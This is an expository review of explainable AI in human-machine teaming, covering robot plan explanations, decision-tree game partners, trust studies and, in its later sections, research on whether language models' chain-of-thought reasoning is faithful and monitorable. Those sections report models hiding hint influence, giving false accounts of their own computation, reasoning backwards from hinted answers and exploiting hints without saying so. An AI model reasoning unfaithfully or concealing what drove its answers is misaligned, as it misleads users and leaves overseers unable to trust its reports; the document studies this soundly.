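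People who asked for an explanation usually reached the right conclusion with all three kinds. They could also tell when a plan patch showed that a plan would work but not that it was the best. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and most said their trust in the robot had grown.

However, every map correction in the study was true. The participants showed that they could work out what a correction implied, but the study didn't test whether they could spot a robot with a faulty map. If a sensor error made the robot wrongly report that corridor B was blocked, its plan would look just as optimal to the commander.

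The robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that the commander already expects, which researchers call an **explicable plan**. Chakraborti and colleagues report these averages:

| Plan | Facts to explain | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

The averages come partly from different maps, so the differences in plan cost are only a rough guide, but they suggest that telling a person a few facts can spare the robot a long detour. Even with explicable plans, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. A person may not notice that a plan is the best one on their own map, especially under time pressure or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

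### Explaining while the robot works

If a plan is long, even a minimal explanation may be too much to take in at once. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) divide the explanation into parts and deliver each one just before the action that would otherwise be puzzling. In the damaged building, the robot could report the blocked corridor before turning into corridor C, and mention a broken lift only when it reached the stairs.

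The parts can't simply go wherever there is time, because a later fact may make an earlier action look wrong. Zakershahrak and colleagues developed three methods that deal with this differently:

- **Match the plan so far.** After each part, the person's expected plan has to agree with the robot's from the start up to the current point, and later parts must not undo this.
- **Match the next action.** Only the robot's next action has to make sense. This assumes that a busy person won't go back over earlier ones.
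- **Match any best plan.** If several plans are equally good in the person's model, the robot's plan has to agree with only one of them. This can make some facts unnecessary.

On ten test problems, the full explanation contained three to six facts, while each part contained between one and two on average.

The researchers then recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover. The instructions left out several facts, including the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while solving spatial puzzles meant to keep them busy. Two of the actions were random and should have raised suspicion. One group received the full explanation at the start, and another received it in parts at times unrelated to the actions.

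| Explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Parts spread without regard to the plan | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Parts matching the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Parts matching the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Parts matching any best plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

People with well-timed explanations judged the actions more accurately and reported less workload overall. The three methods did not differ significantly. Spreading the facts out without regard to the plan was worse than giving them all at the start, so the benefit came from matching each fact to an action, not just from shorter messages.

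The gain came from fewer false alarms. If accuracy means the share of the 30 actions that people judged correctly, the averages imply that people caught about 1.5 of the two random actions with well-timed explanations and 1.7 with the full explanation at the start. The researchers did not test this small difference, but it gives no sign that good timing helped people notice real mistakes. They interpret the fact that people questioned fewer actions as greater trust in the robot. They excluded 56 of the 150 responses for failing to identify the random actions, so the results leave out many people who were worst at noticing mistakes.

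In practice, the robot also has to prepare these explanations in advance. An exact search for parts that never undo one another took too much computing, so Zakershahrak and colleagues used a faster approximation for the first method. The approximation sometimes has to revise earlier parts, which is possible only if the robot hasn't delivered them yet. The robot can therefore spread out the explanation of a plan it has already made, but if another corridor collapses on the way, it needs a new plan and a new explanation.

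## A Minecraft partner that shows its decision tree

The people who supervised the simulated Mars rover only had to judge its actions. Someone who shares the work with an artificial partner has less attention to spare for its reasons. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested whether those reasons are still worth reading by having people build a house with an artificial partner in the video game Minecraft. "Ad hoc" means that the teammates have never worked together, so the person starts without a mental model of the partner.

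The house has four levels and 89 pieces. The partner collects wood and stone and makes planks and tools, but only the person can build. They share materials through a chest. The person can't send messages to the partner but can see the game from its point of view on part of the screen.

### Reading a branch as a reason

A **decision tree** is a set of tests arranged so that each answer leads either to another test or to a result. The Minecraft partner uses one tree to infer what the person is doing, such as building or chopping wood. It uses a second to select its own next job, based on that inference and on facts such as the contents of the chest. Each tree reaches one of four possible results after at most two tests. The second tree has a different version for each of the five phases of building the house.

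Here is an invented tree of the second kind:

| First test | Second test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The person is crafting | Fewer than 4 pieces of wood in the chest | Chop birch wood |
| The person is crafting | 4 or more pieces of wood in the chest | Craft planks |
| The person is not crafting | The partner has a pickaxe | Mine cobblestone |
| The person is not crafting | The partner has no pickaxe | Craft a pickaxe |

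Each row is one branch of the decision tree, and reading it backwards gives the reason for the action. The partner is chopping birch because the person is crafting and the chest holds fewer than four pieces of wood. The neighbouring rows show what the partner would do under other conditions. With more wood in the chest, it would craft planks instead. A person who wants cobblestone can also see that they can get it if they stop crafting once the partner has a pickaxe.

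The real display highlighted the branch in use. It was faithful, like MYCIN's answers, because the partner ran the same tree that people saw. But the researchers had designed the trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot with 30 people, so they did not have to make a learned policy readable.

Paleja and colleagues compared showing the decision tree with showing nothing and with showing a status message, a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood". The message gives the agent's action but not the tests that led to it, so it shares situation awareness without explaining the decision, although they call both the tree and the message explanations.

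### What people learned by watching

In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The game stopped every two minutes, and they answered three questions at each of Endsley's levels.

| Level | Example of a question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | How much wood is in the chest? | No significant differences |
| 2. Comprehension | Does the robot use the amount of wood in the chest to make decisions? | Status beat no display (p < 0.05); the tree beat no display (p < 0.001) and status (p < 0.05) |
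| 3. Projection | What will the robot do next if the human repeats the current action? | The tree beat no display (p < 0.05) |

The overall differences were significant at level 2 (χ²(2) = 34.2, p < 0.001) and level 3 (F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < 0.05). Paleja and colleagues conclude that at level 1, seeing both players' views of the game was enough. The questions probably mattered too, since 10 of the 12 in the level 1 pool asked for counts of materials or blocks, which a message like "Chop Birch Wood" doesn't contain.

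A message without reasons still improved comprehension, probably because many level 2 questions asked which jobs were possible under the partner's current strategy. Someone who has just read "Craft Axe" knows that crafting an axe is one of them. The message also included the partner's inference about the person, such as "Human is Crafting", which hints that the partner takes the person's activity into account.

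The tree offered information for projection that the message did not. The level 3 questions included what would have to be true for the robot to mine cobblestone, and viewers could find the answer by following a branch, though they had no other task to do at the same time.

### Building against the clock

The second study had 30 participants, aged 18 to 23, who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They built the house alone, then three more times with the partner, once with each display in random order. They believed they were working with three different partners, but all three ran the same program. Half the participants could see information from both trees, and the other half only from the tree that selected the partner's jobs. The study measured performance by how long the team took to finish the house.

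People who had built quickly alone also tended to build quickly with the partner (F(1, 26) = 23.5, p < 0.001). The solo times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues analysed 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" separately:

- **Novices** finished faster with the status message than with no display or with the tree (p < 0.05 for each comparison). The tree gave them no significant benefit over no display. Seeing one tree's information or both made no significant difference.
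- **Experts** took longer with a display than without one (t(33) = 2.09, p < 0.05). They also took longer when they could see information from both trees instead of one (F(1, 15) = 5.27, p < 0.05).

The display that had taught viewers the most helped neither group build faster.

Paleja and colleagues attribute the difference to the attention that explanations take up. The short message helped novices more than reading it distracted them, but the tree took too much of their attention. Because the partner behaved like a sensible collaborator, experts may already have expected what it would do, so the displays only distracted them. The slower times with two trees are consistent with this explanation, as is the second RoboLeader experiment, in which reasons stopped helping once people had the route information themselves.

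The evidence for this account is thin. The researchers divided the participants after finding the clusters, and both expert results have p-values of about 0.04, so different results in a few builds could have changed the conclusion. The "novices" had also passed a tutorial that excluded real beginners. Participants' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between displays, so the ratings are not evidence that the tree was more demanding.

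Paleja and colleagues tested awareness in a separate study of viewers so that the questions wouldn't interrupt the builders. They then assumed that the same displays would give builders the same awareness, but a builder who never looked at the tree would have learned nothing from it. The results therefore can't distinguish builders who understood the partner but had no use for the knowledge from builders who were too busy to acquire it.

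The expert result gives the coastguard reason to be careful with screens that change while people work quickly, but not to withhold explanations from experienced analysts. The Minecraft partner never recommended anything, so its explanations could help people coordinate with it but not catch bad advice.

### A tree that people can edit

Could a partner learn a policy that people can read? Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, trained decision trees for Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. They used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error in many small steps. A yes-or-no test is hard to improve in this way, because a slight change to it usually changes nothing. The method therefore starts with soft tests:

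y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here, x is the features of the situation, w their weights, b a threshold and α how sharply the test separates the two sides. Suppose a test uses only the number of onions in a pot, with a weight of 1, a threshold of 2 and α = 1. Three onions give y = 0.73, a fairly firm "yes". The method then restricts each test to a single feature and makes its result a yes or no, so this test becomes "more than 2 onions". It also removes branches that can never apply or that repeat an earlier test. One finished tree had only two results and the other had three.

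Each branch of the tree ended in a set of probabilities for different actions, because trees that always gave one action did not learn to perform as well. A branch could therefore show why the agent was likely to fetch an onion, but not why it fetched an onion instead of a tomato on a particular occasion, because the agent chose at random according to those probabilities.

Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Between rounds, one group could edit the agent's tree, a second saw a tree that the agent had updated itself, and a third saw a tree that never changed. The fourth group's agent used that same unchanging tree, but the group never saw it. The fifth group had a neural network as a partner.

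People who saw the unchanging tree did not measurably benefit compared with people who worked with the same agent without seeing its tree. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The tree also had only two or three results, so it may have been simple enough to guess from the agent's behaviour. Distraction during play can't be the reason, because people studied the tree between rounds, when they had no soup to make.

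In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could change the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it (p < 0.05), and they improved from round to round (p < 0.01). Participants who were already familiar with decision trees improved more. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass ingredients to each other, no group improved significantly. Ratings of the editing screen varied widely, from good to poor.

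The neural network outscored every tree in the kitchen with the barrier, and every tree that people couldn't edit in the other one. This is not evidence that hiding a policy helps, because the network was the better cook from the start:

| Average score with a simulated partner | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with a barrier | 315 | 403 |
| Kitchen with optional cooperation | 171 | 295 |

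Two simple programs that shared ingredients scored 408 in the second kitchen, far more than any of the human teams. Here, using a readable policy reduced performance.

If an agent doesn't use a decision tree, researchers can fit one to its behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) does this for agents in games and simulated search and rescue. Participants read text explanations of the agents' behaviour, judge whether the explanations are reasonable and helpful, and predict the agent's next move. Such a post-hoc tree is faithful only where it matches the agent's own policy. The participants are also observers, like the viewers in the first Minecraft study, so they may have more attention to spare than a teammate would.

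### Measuring how much to leave out

A designer might want an explanation more detailed than a status message but less detailed than a full tree. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) offers a way to find one. It focuses on explaining reward functions, which give a value to each situation an agent could be in and so determine which plans count as good. Listing every value would be accurate but tiring to read. An **abstraction** groups several situations and describes them together.

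The **information bottleneck** method looks for the abstraction that maximises this quantity:

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

X is the original description of the situation, Y is its reward and Z is the abstraction. The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits the abstraction keeps about the reward. The second, complexity, is the number of bits it keeps about the original description. A higher β penalizes complexity more, which produces fewer and broader groups.

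Suppose the analyst's system rates the risk to cables in four equally common sea areas at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and the display colours the areas on a map. She estimates each area's risk from the average for its colour. **Distortion** is the average of her squared errors:

| Map | Areas that share a colour | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | All four | 0 bits | 0.17 |
| Two colours, similar risks together | 0 with 0.2; 0.8 with 1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
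| Two colours, risks mixed | 0 with 0.8; 0.2 with 1 | 1 bit | 0.16 |
| Four colours | None | 2 bits | 0 |

The second and third maps each use two colours and are equally complex, but the second is almost as useful as the fourth, which is twice as complex, while the third is barely more useful than a single colour. The two-colour maps have the same informativeness because each keeps one bit about the risk. Informativeness doesn't measure how far off an estimate is, so Sanneman and colleagues measured distortion instead.

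They tested people on both quantities. To vary distortion without changing complexity, they generated some abstractions to predict the real reward and others to predict something irrelevant, such as a square's horizontal position. One experiment, with 51 people, used grids of 25 squares, and the other, with 47, used a chart of colours whose reward depended on how blue they were. Participants saw between one and eight groups, then ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could through a grid and rated their workload.

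| Reward function | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, values falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth change | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, change in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

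These are rank correlations, where −1 means understanding always fell as distortion rose. The link between distortion and the ranking score held in every case. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, and became significant in both experiments only when the researchers combined the two reward functions and accounted for differences between people.

The path scores for colours suggest that layout matters as well as content. In the first experiment, the abstraction appeared on the grid where people drew their path. In the second, they had to apply what they had learned from the colour chart to a separate grid. Some people also found the best path by luck, even with an abstraction that gave no useful information.

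Sanneman and colleagues propose that a designer start from the highest workload a person can accept, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the abstraction with the least distortion at that complexity. But in the Minecraft results, experts slowed down without reporting more work, so a limit based on workload ratings would have missed the problem. The participants in the 2023 experiments had no time limit and no teammate to keep up with, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how much an explanation burdens people during a shared task.

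The method also needs the real reward function to begin with, so even a short explanation still requires a full trace.

### Explaining beforehand, or only when it helps

Another way to save attention is to explain the partner before the work starts. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested this with 60 people on a fast-paced surveillance mission. One group read documentation about the AI agent, another trained alongside it, and a third had no preparation.

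Both kinds of preparation helped people form sophisticated team strategies sooner. The most valuable information was how the agent's decision-making algorithms worked and where it was stronger or weaker than the person. People who read the documentation adopted these strategies fastest, but it also made them cautious, which kept them from high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured training and time to explore. An analyst could learn her system's decision tree this way and then need only a status message during her shift, as long as nobody had changed the tree.

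A system can also withhold information case by case. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), people judge emails and images with help from an AI. Some choose when to request help, but can do so only a limited number of times. For others, a learned policy determines whether they see the AI's information or a message that no assistance is required. People in the second group don't have to decide when to ask, but the message is also a form of advice. If the analyst's system wrongly classified a ship as one she needed no help with, the message would give her a reason to look less closely.

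### Trusting a partner that explains

The Minecraft players liked the tree more than their building times justified. They rated the partner with the tree as closer to them, more intelligent and a better teammate than the partner with no display, and experts and novices gave similar ratings. All three partners ran the same program, so the difference in how intelligent they seemed came from the displays alone. Trust rose significantly only among players who saw the partner's own tree without its inferences about them.

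In the Overcooked experiment, ratings mostly followed performance. People trusted the neural network more than the hidden tree, although they couldn't see how either one made decisions. They rated the editable tree and the network similarly, even where the network scored higher, so being able to change a partner may make up for some of its faults.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which examined loan decisions without teamwork, found that trust rose as explanations became fuller. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that gave context and 4.22 with an interactive one. Explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust better matched the quality of the two AI systems they used. Novices in Minecraft also benefited more than experts from the extra information, but the benefit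 was speed. Higher trust in the loan study could help or harm users, depending on how good the AI was.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that an AI without explanations may sometimes seem more trustworthy than one with them. People may take the lack of explanations as an honest sign that they have to judge some things for themselves. A system that explains everything will eventually give a reason its users consider wrong, which may damage trust more than giving no reason.

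The Minecraft study can't test this argument because its decision tree never showed a false reason. But it suggests that the argument depends on people seeing false reasons and recognising them as false. An analyst who reads that no patrol boat is available while she watches one leave the harbour will rightly trust the system less. If the system had recommended the aircraft without giving a reason, she would have kept trusting it and missed the evidence that its information was out of date.

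## Language-model assistants that write out their reasoning

Suppose the coastguard gives the analyst an assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text one word or part of a word at a time. She asks it about the ship near the cable. It searches port records, reads old incident reports and drafts an assessment that recommends an aircraft. It has no stored rule or decision tree to display, but it can write a fluent reason for almost anything. While it works, it can show her four things:

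| What she sees | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Progress update | "Searching port records for the ship's last three calls" | The assistant's current activity |
| Action log | "02:04 opened port register; 02:06 opened incident report 114" | Ordinary software that records each action |
| Cited source | A link to incident report 114 | The documents the assistant found |
| Written reason | "Aircraft recommended because the approach resembles incident 114 and no patrol boat is free" | Text generated by the language model |

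The progress update shares situation awareness. The log traces only the assistant's actions. If it has no entry for the duty roster, the claim about patrol boats can't have come from a search of tonight's roster. An entry wouldn't prove that the claim came from the roster, because the assistant could open a document that made no difference to its recommendation.

The analyst can use the cited source to check a fact, but not to check whether the recommendation depended on that fact. Incident report 114 may accurately describe a slow ship that damaged a cable, even if the assistant would have recommended an aircraft without the report. Of the four, only the written reason is a claim about what the recommendation depended on, and it is the hardest to check.

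### Why a written reason is not automatically a trace

When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN looked up the rule it was using and printed it. A language model doesn't normally keep such a readable record. It generates its explanation the same way it generates its recommendation, by calculating which words are likely to come next. That calculation may draw on whatever led to the recommendation, but nothing guarantees that it does.

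Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call the supporting details in a model's response an explanation, but note that these details explain why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. Clancey found the same difference when he asked physicians to justify rules they already followed.

The timing of the explanation also matters. Many models now write a **chain of thought**, which is step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. The model uses its earlier words as input for later ones, so once it has written "12 nautical miles at 2 knots takes six hours", it can use the six hours in the rest of the assessment. The reasoning can therefore help produce the answer. A justification that the analyst requests afterwards cannot have contributed to the recommendation. The model may still identify the right cause, but it has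 to reconstruct that cause with the recommendation already in its input.

Reasoning written before an answer may also have no effect on it, if the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote. Researchers can test for this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and others cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task. A developer could change "no boat can arrive in time" to "two boats can arrive in time" in an assistant's reasoning and let it continue. If the assistant still recommended an aircraft, the lack of boats was probably not the reason.

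Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

The best-known test gives a model a hint and checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and others (not the Chen of the SAT model) tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 per cent.

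Young extended the test to 12 models whose developers have released them for anyone to run. The 498 multiple-choice questions covered many academic subjects, with 198 of them at graduate level in science. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
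4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

This took 41,832 runs. Five kinds of hint added text to the question:

| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
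| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

A sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It rarely changed the model's answer, and Young left it out of this comparison. Across the other five, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Model size was a weak predictor of how often a model acknowledged the hint.

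DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its score in the earlier test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between tests, and the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is in general.

The definition of acknowledgement can matter more than the choice of model. For the figures in the table, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as acknowledgement. For the professor hint, that method gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent when the language model judged dependence. Nearly all the reasoning seems to have mentioned the professor, but much of it did not present the professor's view as a reason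 for the answer.

Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so an answer that changed by chance could be counted as influenced by the hint. Such cases would make the models look less faithful than they were. The effect could be largest for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed the fewest answers of the five hints.

The professor hint is the most relevant to the analyst. Suppose she types, "I think this ship is a threat. What do you make of it?" The assistant agrees and cites the ship's slow speed and silent transponder. If her opinion decided its answer, the agreement is not an independent second opinion, and the assistant's written reasoning may not show this. She would do better to ask for its assessment before giving her own view.

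She may also see only the final assessment, without the reasoning that preceded it. Young searched the models' reasoning and final answers for keywords related to the hints. The keywords appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young believes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they were only told to select one answer, so there was little reason for the final answer to mention hints. Either way, a coastguard that wants to investigate a bad recommendation later should keep the full reasoning.

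### Whether leaving something out makes a reason unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests treat a model's failure to mention a hint as proof of unfaithfulness. This treatment assumes that the model's internal computation can be neatly described as a series of steps. A written account may have to leave things out, and what it includes may still be true. If the assistant cites speed and the transponder but not the analyst's opinion, all three may have contributed.

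The objection is a good reason not to call such reasoning fabricated. But the hints in these tests changed the answer, and someone who asks "why this and not that?" wants to know what made the difference. An explanation that omits the hint may be partly accurate and still not answer the analyst's question.

She also cannot assume that what the reasoning leaves out was unimportant. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. If the same pattern held for the assistant, it could rely on a useful incident report without mentioning it.

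Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where models contradict themselves, such as by giving the same answer to logically contradictory questions with a different argument each time. The analyst could test for this by asking in separate conversations whether ship A is longer than ship B and whether ship B is longer than ship A. If the assistant answers "yes" both times with a plausible argument, at least one of the arguments is wrong, and something other than the ships' lengths may be producing the "yes". Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

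The coastguard can test what influenced a particular recommendation, without relying on the assistant's account, by changing the input and running the assistant again, as with the ship classifier. One rerun isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the assistant recommended an aircraft in nine runs out of ten with incident report 114 and three out of ten without it, the report influenced the recommendation. Repeated runs take time and computing power, but they can show the report's influence even if the written reason never mentions it.

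### Comparing the account with the mechanism

Hint tests compare a model's written reasoning with its behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a way to compare that reasoning with what happens inside the network. Researchers look for **features**, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and link them into circuits that show how one feature leads to another. They then change a feature to see whether the output changes.

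For example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features representing that Dallas is in Texas, and others representing that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This showed that Claude was using the state to work out the capital.

The researchers used the same method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the total, while another worked out the last digit. A total in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1.

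The school method is a good justification, and anyone could use it to check the sum, but it was a false account of what the model did. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic directly, without such examples. If so, an assistant might explain a recommendation as a good analyst would, regardless of how it reached that recommendation.

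That account came after the answer, but the researchers also examined reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal features, which included one for the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no evidence of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

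Written reasoning that works backwards from an answer can look just like reasoning that works towards one. Circuit tracing can sometimes tell them apart, but the analyst couldn't use it during her shift. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and researchers needed several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Her assistant may have read thousands. The method could also miss a calculation that took place, so failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding a different mechanism, as researchers did in the addition example.

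### When the model needs its written steps

Models can add two small numbers or copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, but they may depend more on their written reasoning in longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and answers, "Our experiments suggest that it might."

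METR considers requiring faithful reasoning in every situation a very high bar. It compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad, which helps a model with tasks that need planning or a memory of earlier steps. Suppose an assistant must work out which of nine patrol boats can reach a moving ship first, given their speeds, fuel and crews' remaining hours. If it can't do this without writing down intermediate results, those results have to appear in its text. A developer can check whether the assistant needs to write them down by making it answer without the scratchpad and measuring how much its accuracy falls.

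The analyst can rely more on reasoning of this kind, and can check the arithmetic herself. But the argument applies only to the steps the model needs to write, so the assistant could calculate every arrival time on its scratchpad and still choose the aircraft because of something it never wrote down.

According to Young, Chen and others also found that when rewarding models only for the outcome during training led them to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. Training can therefore improve a model's performance without making its reasoning a better guide to how it does the task.

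More recent research has found that models can complete some intermediate steps without writing them out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, studies internal patterns that a model can put into words. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), explains how the researchers found these patterns. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They could then list the words whose patterns were active, even if the model never wrote them.

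In one example, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step problems fell to almost zero.

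The same patterns also affected what Claude reported about itself. The researchers asked it to choose a sport silently and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and when they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby instead. So a model's account of itself can draw on the internal state it describes, although the addition example might suggest otherwise.

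However, these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Anthropic found that Claude was less able to report on the rest. The spider example also shows that a model can use an intermediate step without writing it down, so METR's argument applies only to tasks too long or difficult for the model to do without writing out steps. How long a task must be for this to apply probably varies between models, so a coastguard would have to repeat its tests after replacing the assistant's model.

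In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor.

### How explanations and sources change reliance

Most people who use a language model cannot test its faithfulness, and decide from the response itself whether to believe it. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in nine of them.

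The participants then retried the same questions with follow-up requests, such as asking the assistant for a step-by-step explanation or challenging its answer. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample was small, but the results give the analyst little reason to expect that asking the assistant to explain further will reveal its mistakes.

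Kim and colleagues followed this with an experiment on 308 adults in the United States, recruited online. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an invented model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance. Theta answered four of the eight questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
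|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

An explanation alone led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. When people had both an explanation and sources, they accepted wrong answers about as often as when they had neither.

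People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. The wrong answers were often the more plausible ones. An analyst working in her own field would probably know more to begin with, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the percentages.

If people kept the same habits whatever the assistant's accuracy, they would give this many correct answers out of 100:

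| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right 50 times | 44.5 | 47.7 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| Assistant right 80 times | 58.1 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 68.5 |

With the better assistant, an explanation alone is slightly more useful than sources alone, because there are fewer wrong answers that an explanation could make convincing. Providing both works best, but people would do better still by accepting every answer the assistant gives, which would get them 80 correct.

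Explanations also made people less likely to write a follow-up question that they would have liked to ask. When Theta gave a right answer with neither an explanation nor sources, 71.4 per cent wrote one, compared with 28.2 per cent when it gave an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were similar, at 65.3 and 27.6 per cent. An assistant that always explains its answers may therefore discourage the analyst from asking for the explanation she needs.

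### Links that people rarely open

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one for every answer that had sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open any. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway.

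Sources can make an answer look more credible even if nobody opens them. Some participants said they trusted Theta more when it supplied sources, and 29 said they had gone against an answer because it had none. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which search engines based on language models often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources didn't support. If the analyst's assistant did the same, she might trust it more because of links she hadn't read, even though reading them would have changed her mind.

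The assistant could make checking easier by quoting the relevant source sentence beside each claim. For "no patrol boat is free", it could show the line from tonight's roster with the time of its last update. Separate software should copy that line, because a language model can misquote it.

### Mistakes that readers notice and mistakes they miss

An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting it. In one response, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations.

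Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference. Most people also accepted the answer even when the explanation contradicted itself. Theta's responses were under 180 words, whereas the analyst's assistant might write several pages, giving a ship's speed as 2 knots on the first and 6 knots on the fourth. Simple software could compare the figures and highlight the mismatch for her.

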